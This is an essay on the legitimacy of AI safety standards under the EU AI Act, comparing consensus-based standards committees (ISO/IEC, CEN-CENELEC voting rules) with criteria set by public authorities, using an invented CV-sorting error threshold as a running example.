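# Who May Set AI Safety Standards: Consensus, Imposed Criteria and Procedural Legitimacy

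## What safety standards are and what makes their adoption legitimate

AI safety standards are documents that set out what the developer of an AI system should test, record or achieve before others treat the system as acceptably safe. Standards bodies, governments and AI companies all write them, and members of the public occasionally contribute. These groups disagree about who should make the final decisions. They disagree partly about expertise and speed, and partly about legitimacy, which is whether a given group has the right to make rules that other people have to live with.

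The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the European Union's main AI law, lists software that sorts job applications as a "high-risk" use, alongside exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. The developer of a high-risk system has to show by testing that its safeguards work. Suppose the test measures the share of qualified applicants whom the software wrongly rejects. Someone has to decide whether the limit is 10%, 5% or 1%. If 100,000 qualified people apply, lowering the rate from 10% to 5% spares 5,000 of them a wrong rejection. The easiest way to do this is usually to loosen the filter, which leaves recruiters with more unsuitable applications to read. Testing can measure both kinds of error, but it cannot determine how much of one to accept in exchange for less of the other.

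*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), says that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. It calls instead for general requirements that make developers show that the thresholds they chose are appropriate. Legislators would then set the aim, a committee would set the rules for choosing thresholds, and the developer would choose them.

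### Standards, criteria and consensus

A safety criterion is a single test, threshold or required practice, such as a 5% limit on wrongful rejections. A standard is a document that may contain many criteria or very few numerical ones. The usual definition comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces that definition. It describes a standard as a document of rules or guidance for repeated use, which must be "established by consensus" and have the approval of a recognised body. Standards bodies therefore treat consensus as part of what the word means, and a company's own safety policy is not a standard in this sense, however good its contents.

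The guide's definition of consensus, which the entry *consensus* (2013) in Electropedia gives in full, has two parts. There must be general agreement, with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. There must also be a process that tries to take everyone's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity". Much hangs on the adjectives. Someone has to judge whether an objection is substantial, whether the objector has sustained it, and whether the objector represents an important interest, and a consumer group and a large developer may well judge differently. (Standards bodies also hold formal votes, under rules of their own.)

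ISO (1976) defined a standard more strictly, as a document available to the public and drawn up with the cooperation and "consensus or general approval of all interests affected by it". The current definition of a standard mentions neither public availability nor all affected interests. The definition of consensus still requires seeking the views of all parties concerned, but this is a weaker requirement than obtaining their approval.

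### How a voluntary standard gains force

Nobody has to follow a standard merely because a committee published it. But a hospital group or a ministry can refuse to buy systems that do not meet the standard, and an insurer can make cover depend on it. A large market also gives developers a commercial reason to comply, whatever they think of the committee. HSE's *Published Standards*, a guidance page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that one common standard opens a worldwide market at lower cost, and that a product incompatible with worldwide standards may fail.

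Law is the stronger source, and the AI Act is the case that matters most here. The Act lays down "essential requirements" for high-risk systems in fairly general terms: manage the risks, govern the data, keep logs, allow human oversight, be accurate and robust. A harmonised standard is a European standard that turns such requirements into technical detail at the Commission's request. Pouget, in *Standard Setting*, sets out the steps:

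1. The Commission writes a request, after consulting the standards organisations and other interested parties. For the AI Act it did so in May 2023, and the request went to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that are independent of the EU institutions.
2. National standards bodies send experts to a technical committee, in this case a joint committee named JTC 21. A working group produces a draft by consensus.
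3. In the public enquiry, national bodies collect comments on the draft, and the committee may revise it.
4. Consultants whom the Commission hires check the text against the request before the vote.
5. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the European Commission cites a standard, authorities must presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the system has to disprove conformity. Commission officials attend JTC 21 meetings as observers but do not draft the standard, and the Commission reviews the finished text before deciding whether to cite it.

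A developer may show compliance without using the standard. De Cooman (2025), in *La légitimité de la standardisation de l'équité par le Règlement (UE)*, a lecture on the legitimacy of these standards, argues that this choice is largely theoretical because providers do apply harmonised standards in practice. For some systems, they have an explicit incentive to do so. The provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which are technical requirements that the Commission may adopt when standards are missing or inadequate. A provider that has applied neither must pay for an outside assessment. Drawing on earlier legal scholars, De Cooman concludes that standards organisations are the true regulators of such products. This slightly overstates their role, since the Commission can refuse to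 cite a standard, but they do write the detailed content.

International bodies can also shape that content. Pouget explains that European standards organisations generally defer to ISO and IEC standards where these exist, partly because World Trade Organization rules stop countries from using standards to block trade. But the Commission found that the goals of the existing AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, did not align with the Act, and asked for a new European one.

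That new text, EN 18286, became the first harmonised standard under the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it applies across sectors and covers an AI provider's quality management system, which is how the company organises its work. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, lists all the other requested standards as unfinished, so the developer of the CV-sorting software still has no harmonised standard on accuracy to consult. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as large language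 models. It points their developers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

### Who drafts, who can block and who can compel

Any route to a standard can be described by who drafts the criterion, who can block it, and who can compel others to meet it. This is a better description than the common division into agreed and imposed standards. For example, an invented criterion for the CV-sorting software might require the developer to show before release, on a reference set of applications, that the software wrongly rejects no more than 5% of qualified candidates in any age group. The table shows two ways this criterion might come into force with identical wording.

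| | Through a standards committee | Through a public authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Experts from developers, recruitment firms and a trade union | Officials, after a public consultation |
| Who can block | Any important interest that keeps up its opposition; national standards bodies in a vote; the Commission, by refusing citation | The legislature or a court; developers only by persuading officials or suing |
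| Who can compel | Nobody at first; after citation, regulators can make a firm that ignored the standard prove its own method adequate | The authority, with fines or a sales ban |

A small firm with nobody on the committee has the 5% limit imposed on it in both columns. A large developer with an engineer in the working group could have held out for 8% on the committee route. The job applicants have no say in either column unless somebody speaks for them. Whether a criterion is imposed therefore differs from party to party, because a group can agree on a rule and impose it on everyone else.

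The public authority might also copy the committee's draft into a regulation, in which case the same experts would have written the rule and only the way it is enforced would change. Agreement inside a committee may be weaker than it looks if one company supplies most of the members. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, the rulebook of a large engineering standards organisation, requires committees to watch for dominance by any single interest category, individual or organisation, and to report any they suspect.

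### Legitimacy as a right and as a belief

Who drafts safety standards, blocks them or compels their adoption is a separate question from whether they ought to. *Critical responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political philosophy, distinguishes why people put up with power from whether they should. The word "legitimacy" is used for both, which causes a good deal of confusion.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses in which bodies such as the World Trade Organization can be legitimate. An institution is normatively legitimate if it has the right to rule, and sociologically legitimate if people widely believe that it does. To rule, in their sense, is to make rules and try to secure compliance by attaching disadvantages to breaking them or benefits to following them. They did not have technical committees in mind, but a presumption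 of conformity is a benefit attached to compliance, so CEN, CENELEC and the Commission together rule in this sense when they produce a harmonised standard.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that even when a rule is good, the rule-maker's right to rule adds a content-independent reason to comply, one that does not depend on a favourable view of the particular rule. Members who have agreed to follow a club's rules have such a reason even when they find a rule pointless. Similarly, suppose a body sets a limit of 5% and a developer sincerely thinks it should be 8%. If the body is legitimate, the developer has a reason to meet the 5% limit without first changing its mind. If the body is not legitimate, the developer has only self-interest and the fear of penalties as reasons to comply, and both can fade when circumstances change.

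Buchanan and Keohane hold that a pure coordination rule raises no question of legitimacy when people are unlikely to disagree on it. Once a country drives on the right, for example, nearly everyone gains by doing the same. A file format is close to this kind of rule, but a limit on wrongful rejections is not, because changing the limit moves harm from some people to others.

They also set the bar for legitimacy lower than the bar for justice. People disagree about what justice requires, so if each of them supported only fully just institutions, no institution would get enough support to function, and progress towards justice itself needs functioning institutions. A practical consequence follows for critics of a standards body. If the body is legitimate but flawed, the fitting response is to reform it. If it is illegitimate, its claim on anyone's obedience fails. (They go on to propose a formal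 test for telling the two apart.)

The sociological sense of legitimacy goes back to Max Weber. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) recounts, Weber held that every system of authority rests on a belief among those who obey, whether in tradition, in the person of the ruler or in legality. He thought such belief produced more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit. Surveys and experiments can test that claim, but they cannot show that the belief is justified. The public may trust a committee that one company controls, or distrust a fair one. The political theorist David Beetham took the middle position that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's own beliefs. On that view, a committee that claims to represent all interests lacks legitimacy if it does not represent them, even if nobody has noticed.

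### Input, output and throughput

Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) uses two phrases from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address to explain where a right to set rules might come from. Government *by* the people gives input legitimacy, which means that binding decisions should originate in the authentic preferences of those they bind, who can then regard the rules as their own. Output legitimacy comes from government *for* the people. Decisions should serve the common interest, above all by solving problems that people cannot solve individually, through markets or through voluntary cooperation.

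Consensus provides strong input legitimacy. Scharpf traces its appeal to a maxim of Roman law, that no wrong is done to someone who consents. Its output legitimacy is weaker, because the search for agreement among people with conflicting preferences may prevent any effective solution. Majority or hierarchical decision avoids this deadlock but needs safeguards against abuse, such as individual rights, independent courts and officials who answer to voters. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, found the same tension in European policy, where broad agreement among governments prevented most legitimacy problems but was unlikely on a range of new challenges.

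The Roman maxim covers only those who consented. If every developer agrees to a 10% limit, no developer has a complaint, but the wrongly rejected applicant has not consented. Scharpf was concerned with a related mismatch, between the people who make a decision in one country and the people it affects in another. A standards committee has no electorate, so anyone who claims input legitimacy for it has to say whose agreement counts.

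In 2013 Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued that the pair left out what happens between input and output. Schmidt's term for the quality of that process is throughput legitimacy, and it has five components:

- efficacy, or whether the process works and its rules are adequate;
- accountability, or whether decision-makers answer for what they decide;
- transparency, or whether outsiders can see the process and the decisions;
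- inclusiveness;
- openness to consultation with organised interests.

Accountability requires transparency, but it also requires a forum that scrutinises the decision-makers. A committee that publishes all its minutes is still unaccountable if no such forum exists.

Schmidt also proposed that strong output can sometimes make up for weak input, and vice versa, but that good throughput makes up for neither. On this account, an incompetent, corrupt or biased process still discredits a decision, however wide the participation and however good the result. This is a plausible conjecture about public perception, which the article illustrates with examples from EU politics but does not measure. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) maintains that throughput cannot replace input or output, but that a system cannot do without it.

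Scholars who apply the scheme to standards do not always classify the same things in the same way. De Cooman treats the right of small firms and consumer groups to take part in standards work as input. Schmidt would put much of it under throughput and reserve input for pressure on elected representatives. For standards, the simplest approach is to count who has a seat and a vote as input, and how the committee treats its participants as throughput.

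De Cooman finds problems under all three headings. On output, harmonised standards have worked more reliably for interoperability than for safety. De Cooman's example is a breast implant filled with industrial silicone, although EU law required medical grade. A German certification body approved it, and some 400,000 women worldwide received it. The requirement was sound but the checking failed, so the case is better evidence about enforcement than about who should write standards. On throughput, De Cooman notes that the EU's top court can interpret a harmonised standard but has no jurisdiction to annul one, which leaves a gap in judicial review.

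### Whether fair procedure matters in itself

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone loses something when a small panel of specialists decides on safety thresholds instead of an open committee, if the panel would choose better thresholds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the positions for democratic decisions in general.

Instrumentalists judge a procedure by the decisions it produces, but they can still favour wide participation. One argument for it is the Condorcet jury theorem. If each member of a committee independently has a 60% chance of picking the better of two thresholds, a majority of three members is right about 65% of the time, a majority of eleven about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Members who share an employer, training and test data do not judge independently, however, and if each member is more likely to be wrong than right, enlarging the committee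 makes the majority worse. Instrumentalists can also argue that people with different backgrounds notice different mistakes. But if they found that specialists made better decisions, they would leave the decisions to the specialists.

Pure proceduralists hold that a suitably fair process makes its result legitimate, whatever the result. They argue that people share no standard for judging outcomes, so a fair way of settling the disagreement is the only basis for legitimacy. David Estlund objects that flipping a coin is also fair. A coin toss between proposed safety limits of 5% and 10% would favour neither side, but few people would accept a limit chosen that way. Proceduralists reply that a coin toss does not treat people as equals in the way a vote or public deliberation does, or that it doesn't expose claims to criticism as a good process would. Mixed views require both a fair process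 and results of reasonable quality.

A mixed view seems the most defensible for safety criteria, because a threshold combines two kinds of judgement. Whether a test on a reference set predicts errors in real recruitment is a factual question. Specialists may know the answer better than others, and a fair procedure does not make a bad test predict any better. But no factual standard settles how many qualified people an employer may wrongly turn away. The proceduralist has the stronger case on that question, and the specialists' knowledge of statistics gives them no special claim to decide it.

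## The case for consensus among interested parties

Defenders of consensus argue that the people a safety rule concerns should work it out among themselves. Hallensleben (2025), who chairs JTC 21, makes this case in *Generative AI and international standardization*. Hallensleben says that standardisation "is not democratic" and that its legitimacy comes from how committees work, whereas a law's comes from elected institutions. Committee members keep working on a draft until most stakeholders can agree to it, and "most" generally means close to unanimity. The committee must also include the full range of stakeholders the standard affects, and its chair and secretary must seek out any group that is missing.

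JTC 21's secretariat made a similar case to EU governments in September 2025. Its slides, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), describe large and small businesses, researchers, consumers and non-governmental organisations who "collectively agree on the content of the standards". The secretariat concedes that consensus takes time but calls it crucial to quality. The European Commission has relied on standards bodies for the technical detail of its product rules since 2008, though its AI Office staff continually assess JTC 21's drafts as the working groups write them.

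The strength of the case for consensus depends a lot on what "agree" means in a committee, and understanding that requires following a draft through the rules.

### From proposal to published standard

Suppose a national standards body wants an international standard for CV-sorting software, including the 5% limit on wrongful rejections. It would follow the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rulebook that has governed the committees of both organisations since 5 October 2026. The members are national bodies, and in joint ISO and IEC committees each country has one vote. For each committee, a national body chooses either to participate, which obliges it to vote and contribute, or to observe.

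The national body first sends the committee a proposal with a justification, a project leader and at least an outline of the text. Participating members normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and four or five of the approving members, depending on the committee's size, must also promise to provide experts. A member that votes no must give a reason for its vote to count, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the reason is good.

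A working group of experts then writes the text. National bodies appoint most of them, but the experts act in a personal capacity, so an engineer can argue for a test that the national body back home later votes against. Once the experts agree on a working draft, it goes to the national bodies as a committee draft, usually for eight weeks of comments. This is the main opportunity to object. The committee has to respond to every comment, and it goes through draft after draft until the chair finds consensus among the participating members or the committee gives up. (The chair may skip this stage if the experts already agree and skipping it would not endanger consensus.)

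The Guide 2 definition of consensus does not say who decides whether an objection is serious enough to count. ISO/IEC leave that to the committee's leadership. Opposition is "sustained" only if people voice it at minuted meetings, an important part of the interest concerned maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. The leaders also decide, case by case, which interests are "concerned". If they find sustained opposition, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", and they may record it and proceed. If they doubt that there is consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of participating members can settle the matter.

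The next stage is the enquiry, a 12-week vote open to every national body, including those that took no part in the committee. A draft has to pass two tests:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes that come without technical comments.

Suppose 30 national bodies, all participating members, vote on the CV-sorting draft. Twenty vote yes, eight vote no and give technical reasons, and two abstain, leaving 28 votes to count. The yes share of 71% (20/28) passes the first test, but the no share of 29% (8/28) fails the second, so the draft is rejected. When only participating members vote, the limit on negative votes is always the harder test, because it amounts to requiring 75% in favour. The committee could get this draft approved by persuading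 one opponent to vote yes, which would bring the no share to exactly a quarter (7/28). Persuading one opponent to abstain would not be enough (7/27 is 26%), but persuading two would be (6/26 is 23%).

The two-thirds test prevents national bodies that did none of the work on a draft from pushing it through without enough support from those that did. If participating members split 14 to 8 in favor and ten non-participating bodies all vote yes, only a quarter of the total vote is against. The draft still fails, because just 64% of the participating members supported it.

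A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes in response to comments, it either repeats the enquiry or puts a final draft to a six-week vote. The final draft must pass the same two tests, and the committee can make no further technical changes to it. If the vote fails, the committee can revise the draft, drop it, or publish it as a Technical Specification, a document for subjects on which a full standard is not yet possible. A project that has not reached the final stage within 36 months lapses automatically unless it gets a single extension of up to a year.

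A national body that objects to a decision has eight weeks to appeal. Appeals go from a subcommittee to its parent committee, then to the organisation's technical management board, and finally to its council board. The appellant can argue that the committee broke the rules, or that its decision is bad for trade or for public concerns such as safety, health and the environment. An appeal over the content of a draft must also raise a question of principle or a danger to the reputation of ISO or IEC. Work on the draft continues during an appeal, up to and including the final vote.

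### How the European procedure differs

The same broad pattern appears in CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026). Experts draft in a personal capacity, a 12-week enquiry combines public comment with a vote, and an eight-week formal vote follows. The committee must decide what to do about each comment, and if it holds a meeting to resolve them, it should make it as easy as possible for the people who commented to attend. If the enquiry vote is positive and the committee accepts no technical changes, it may skip the formal vote. (CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure further for late AI standards in October 2025.)

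A European vote has greater consequences than an international one. Once CEN or CENELEC approves a standard in a count of all members, every national body, including those that voted against it, must adopt the identical text, usually within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The voting thresholds also differ. JTC 21 is a joint committee, so each of its drafts follows the rules of whichever organisation leads on it. The table applies each set of rules to the invented ballot.

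| | First test | Second test | 20 for, 8 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | At least two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour | No more than a quarter of all votes against | Fails |
| CEN | At least 55% of votes in favour | Countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all countries voting | Passes if the 20 countries are populous enough |
| CENELEC | More than half of votes in favour | At least 71% of weighted votes in favour | Passes if the 20 countries carry enough weight |

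So a draft that eight countries could stop at ISO might well pass in Europe. For standards the Commission has requested, there is also a separate count of "Blue-type" members, broadly the national bodies of countries in the EU's single market. Under CEN's *Voting policy*, the standard passes if the Blue-type members vote yes, even if the full membership votes no. If the full membership votes yes and the Blue-type members vote no, the organisation's technical board discusses the matter, and the Blue-type members decide if the board cannot reach consensus.

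Companies, trade unions and consumer groups never vote in their own right. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* calls this the national delegation principle. A trade union that wants a stricter limit has to persuade its national standards body, which should abstain if the interests at home cannot agree. Either industry or a trade union can therefore keep its country from voting for a limit it opposes by refusing to agree.

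### The arguments for consensus

No single office knows everything a rule on CV-sorting software must take into account. The developer knows how the filter handles oddly formatted applications. Recruiters know which kinds of applicant the reference set leaves out, and a disability organisation may know that the software tends to reject people with long gaps in their work history. A committee can bring these people together while the rule is still a draft and mistakes are easy to fix. Hallensleben makes the narrower claim that lawmakers often lack specialist technical knowledge and that ISO and IEC generally have it.

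The argument that committees pool knowledge is weaker for the newest systems. Hallensleben acknowledges that most of the engineers needed for a standard on generative AI work for large developers, which were too busy competing to make standards work a priority.

A second argument is that people comply more willingly with rules they helped to write. ISO and IEC call consensus a necessary condition for standards that will be "accepted and widely used". This is plausible, because a company whose engineers sat in the working group knows that the required test is feasible and has already had its objections answered. But consensus does not ensure adoption. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who reported that adoption of international AI standards was generally low, except for the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, which some companies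 had begun to use.

Roberts and Ziosi trace the problem to incentives. Companies adopt a standard for connecting devices because their products would not work without it, and railways need a common gauge for the same reason. A safety standard mostly protects other people and costs the company that follows it, so companies usually need pressure from the law, customers or concern for their reputation. Consensus might make a developer less reluctant to accept a 5% limit, but it doesn't give the developer a reason to want one.

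Consensus also protects minorities better than ordinary majority rule does. In the ISO ballot above, eight countries out of 28 stopped a draft that 20 supported. Even a lone objector is entitled to a response, which can matter a great deal if the objection is that the test doesn't work. CEN states in a report on its duties under EU standardisation law that it replied to and took due account of all comments from national bodies, the Commission and the other European standards organisations. This is CEN's own account, however, and a committee can reply to a comment without changing the draft.

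Losing is also less final because standards bodies revisit what they publish. They hold technical comments that arrive too late for one edition until the next. CEN and CENELEC review their own standards at least every five years. At ISO and IEC, the committee sets a "stability date", by which it must decide whether to confirm, change or withdraw the document. This system starts in May 2027, according to a circular to ISO's committees (ISO, 2026). The first date can be no more than five years away, but each later confirmation can last up to 12. Twelve years is a long time in AI, but a committee can start a revision whenever it likes, so the long limit does harm only if nobody pushes for one.

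The last argument is that shared standards make trade easier. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* describes the national members' work as helping to build the internal market by "removing barriers to trade". A developer can then test its software once instead of against a different standard in each country, and international standards extend this benefit beyond Europe.

But a common standard also stops countries from going further. Under the CEN-CENELEC "standstill" policy, a national body may not publish a standard that contradicts a European one or adds requirements within its scope. If a country's standards body came to think that the right limit was 3%, it could not simply write that into a national standard. (It could request an exemption or, for an urgent safety problem, an amendment to the European standard, which should take no more than four months.)

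A single standard that contains value judgements may not be lawful everywhere. American employers use a four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. An expert whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. The trade argument is therefore stronger for methods of measurement than for limits like the 5%.

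### Agreement among those in the room

These arguments all assume that the right people have agreed. A committee can reach unanimous agreement without including anyone who has been turned down for a job by a CV filter. Hallensleben admits that unequal resources limit the legitimacy of standards "to some extent". Large companies employ people to work on standards full time, while experts from universities and civil society often fit the work around other jobs and may struggle to pay for travel. The full-time experts also know the procedures better, which helps them advance their employers' agenda.

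Defenders reply that absent groups have several ways to be heard. National bodies must take account of all the interests the work affects. Anyone can comment on a European draft during the public enquiry, and JTC 21 has set up a task group on inclusiveness. European organisations representing consumers, small firms and other interests can send an observer to a committee and experts to its working groups.

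These measures help people who already have the time and knowledge to use them. Somebody still has to read a technical draft, notice that the reference set contains too few older applicants, and turn up to defend the point against professionals. Hallensleben counts inclusion as one of only two sources of legitimacy, so "to some extent" seems too mild. How much a missing group matters depends on the question. The absence of job applicants may do little damage to a standard on keeping logs, but it does a lot of damage to a decision about how many applicants an employer may wrongly reject.

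### What the need to agree does to a rule

Suppose that the affected groups are all present, and that the trade union insists on a limit of 5% while the developers insist on 8%. Either figure leaves somebody objecting. They can easily avoid the dispute by writing that the provider shall set an "appropriate" limit and document the reasons, which everyone can accept because it leaves the limit undecided.

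There is some evidence that committees avoid such decisions. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that standards work tends to focus on what counts as a proper procedure and has not traditionally dealt with social questions such as fairness. Roberts and Ziosi also point to ISO/IEC TR 24027, a document on bias in AI, which treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. The document is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is a Technical Report, a type of document that may not contain requirements, so the committee had no requirement to water down. The interviews record what experts believe about the process, so a comparison of early drafts with published texts would be better evidence.

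One reply is that general wording is sometimes right because a standard may be unable to set thresholds for every high-risk system, as the JRC noted. In Europe, the Commission can also refuse to cite a text that is too vague to support the law.

Roberts and Ziosi go further and propose that standards bodies handle well-established, higher-level matters such as risk management, and leave detailed tests to quicker organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes. For instance, a standard might require a developer to evaluate its model, and the developer could do so with benchmarks from MLCommons, an engineering consortium. This is sensible for questions of measurement. For the 5% limit, however, it mostly shifts the problem elsewhere, because the committee's legitimacy would cover only the framework, while the limit itself would be set by organisations that have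 no duty to seek consensus among the people affected.

### When the majority goes ahead anyway

Hallensleben's "close to unanimity" is also well above what the voting rules require. In CEN, 16 countries (57% of 28) can outvote the other 12 if they represent enough of the population and the Blue-type count does not go against them. Before that stage, a European technical committee that cannot reach consensus may decide by a majority of its members to put a draft to the vote, as long as it records any sustained opposition. ISO/IEC state that the concept of sustained opposition does not apply to the enquiry and final ballots, which depend only on the number of votes.

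Committees may well come closer to unanimity than the rules require, but there is a good reason not to require it. If any important interest could veto a standard, a large developer that wanted no limit on wrongful rejections of job applicants could get its way by refusing every proposed figure. The power to override an objector protects applicants and the developer equally from each other.

An objector who loses can appeal, but only through a national body. A consumer group whose national body voted yes has no separate right of appeal at ISO or IEC. At CEN and CENELEC, the technical boards rule on appeals. Each board consists of its president, vice-presidents and one delegate from each national member, so the objector would be asking the organisations that approved the standard to reconsider it.

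An outvoted party has not agreed to the decision, so the Roman maxim about consent gives the committee no authority over it. The committee can claim only that it heard and answered the objector and followed rules everyone knew in advance. A parliament can make the same claim to the losing side in a vote, and voters can also remove its members at the next election.

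## The case for criteria set by public authorities

People who want public authorities to set AI safety criteria argue that how much risk is acceptable and who has to bear it are political choices. They want bodies that answer to voters and courts to make those choices, because voters cannot remove a standards committee as they can a parliament. Specialists would still measure the risk and design the tests.

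ANEC and BEUC's *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024) makes this argument about European law. ANEC represents consumers inside the standards organisations, and BEUC is the umbrella group of Europe's national consumer associations. Both credit standards with making products safer, and ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, but they oppose standards that settle questions of value. They want EU law to bar harmonised standards from defining or interpreting ethical values or the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The ban would also cover religion, ideology and matters that employers and trade unions settle between themselves. The two groups suggest modelling the ban on the principles of DIN, Germany's standards body.

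### What a vague law leaves to a committee

ANEC and BEUC's main example is the AI Act. The Commission's draft required developers to examine their data for "possible biases" but did not define the term, so whoever writes the standard has to decide what counts as bias.

Suppose 1,000 people under 50 and 1,000 people over 50 apply for jobs through the CV-sorting software. The jobs require a certificate that colleges introduced recently, so 500 of the younger applicants are qualified but only 300 of the older ones are. The software wrongly rejects 5% of the qualified people in each group and accepts no unqualified applicants. It therefore selects 475 younger applicants and 285 older ones.

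The software wrongly rejects applicants from both groups at the same rate, but it may be discriminating under the American four-fifths rule, because it selects 28.5% of older applicants and 47.5% of younger ones, a ratio of 60%. To reach 80% without selecting fewer younger applicants, it would have to select 380 older ones, at least 80 of them unqualified. An engineer can calculate both measures but cannot determine by testing which one the law ought to use. A committee that writes one of them into a harmonised standard therefore makes a choice about discrimination that no legislature has voted on.

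According to the European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a harmonised standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements and leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard on bias probably cannot do both under a law this open, because picking a measure would interpret the law and not picking one would leave the choice to the developer.

ANEC and BEUC would require legislators to define their requirements precisely before anyone turns them into harmonised standards. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which already checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, would examine each proposal for hidden delegation. This would work for a definition of bias but less well for numerical limits, since a parliament is no better able than a committee to set an accuracy threshold for every high-risk system. It would be more practical for the legislature to decide which errors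 count and for a regulator accountable to it to set the limits for particular uses.

### The legal argument about delegation

EU law contains an older version of this argument. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private bodies run a levy on scrap metal. In *Meroni* (1958), the EU's top court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers under its own supervision, but not wide discretion, because responsibility would then pass to whoever exercised it. On this reasoning, the Commission could ask a committee how to measure wrongful rejections, but would have to decide for itself how many to permit.

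The Commission usually answers that it "does not delegate political powers" to standards organisations, a phrase ANEC and BEUC quote from its handbook on standardisation. On this view, the organisations have a technical role, and companies are free to ignore their standards.

The court made that answer harder to sustain in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). An Irish builder had bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and damaged the building, and the builder sued the supplier. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret a text written by a private organisation. The EU court held that it could, because a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law". The Commission requests the standard, supervises the work and publishes the reference that gives it legal effect. (The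 court also held that the presumption of conformity did not settle whether the stone was good enough under the contract.)

The judges treated the Commission's "detailed monitoring" as part of what turns a private text into public law, so that justification is weak if the monitoring is superficial. They did not decide whether the system delegates too much, which the Irish court had not asked.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, based a complaint on this point. It argued that the Commission must ensure that a process that produces EU law respects the rule of law, and that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. The complaint led to an inquiry and to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

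In its reply to the inquiry, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work and check the final drafts. It added that after it cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. But it maintained that it may not interfere with technical content as long as the procedure follows EU law and the text fits the legislation.

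If the choice between two measures of bias is technical content, then on the Commission's account no public authority makes it. If the choice is about whether the standard fits the legislation, the Commission can reject the committee's choice, but the committee still chooses first. The delegation argument is strong for choices like this one and for the 5% limit, but it has little force against a standard format for logs.

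### When the Commission may write the rules itself

Article 41 of the AI Act gives the Commission an alternative to the committee. It may adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements of its own. The text, which the European Commission's *Article 41* reproduces in full, sets two conditions. First, the Commission must have requested a standard, and one of these things must have happened:

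- no European standards organisation accepted the request;
- the standard missed its deadline;
- the standard does not do enough about fundamental rights;
- the standard does not comply with the request.

Second, the Commission must not have cited a harmonised standard on the same requirements or expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

The Commission must tell a committee of national representatives that it considers these conditions met. While drafting, it must consult the Act's advisory forum, whose members come from industry, small firms, civil society and universities, and include CEN and CENELEC. A second committee of national representatives then votes on the draft and can block it by a qualified majority, which is 55% of member states with 65% of the EU's population. The thresholds are almost the same as in a CEN vote, and the main difference is that governments vote instead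 of national standards bodies.

If the Commission used this power to set the 5% limit on wrongful rejections, a developer that met the limit would have a presumption of conformity, as it would with a harmonised standard. A developer using another method would have to justify it as at least equivalent. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* calls common specifications "mandatory", which is slightly too strong, but a developer that wanted to allow 8% wrongful rejections would find it difficult to justify that as equivalent.

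The Act still gives priority to consensus. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 41* describes common specifications as an "exceptional fall back solution". When the Commission cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements as a common specification, it must repeal the specification. The Commission also cannot yet write common specifications for general-purpose models, because it must first request standards for them and has never done so.

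The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Articles 40 and 42 but left Article 41 unchanged. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and its recitals cite delays in standards, common specifications and guidance as one reason.

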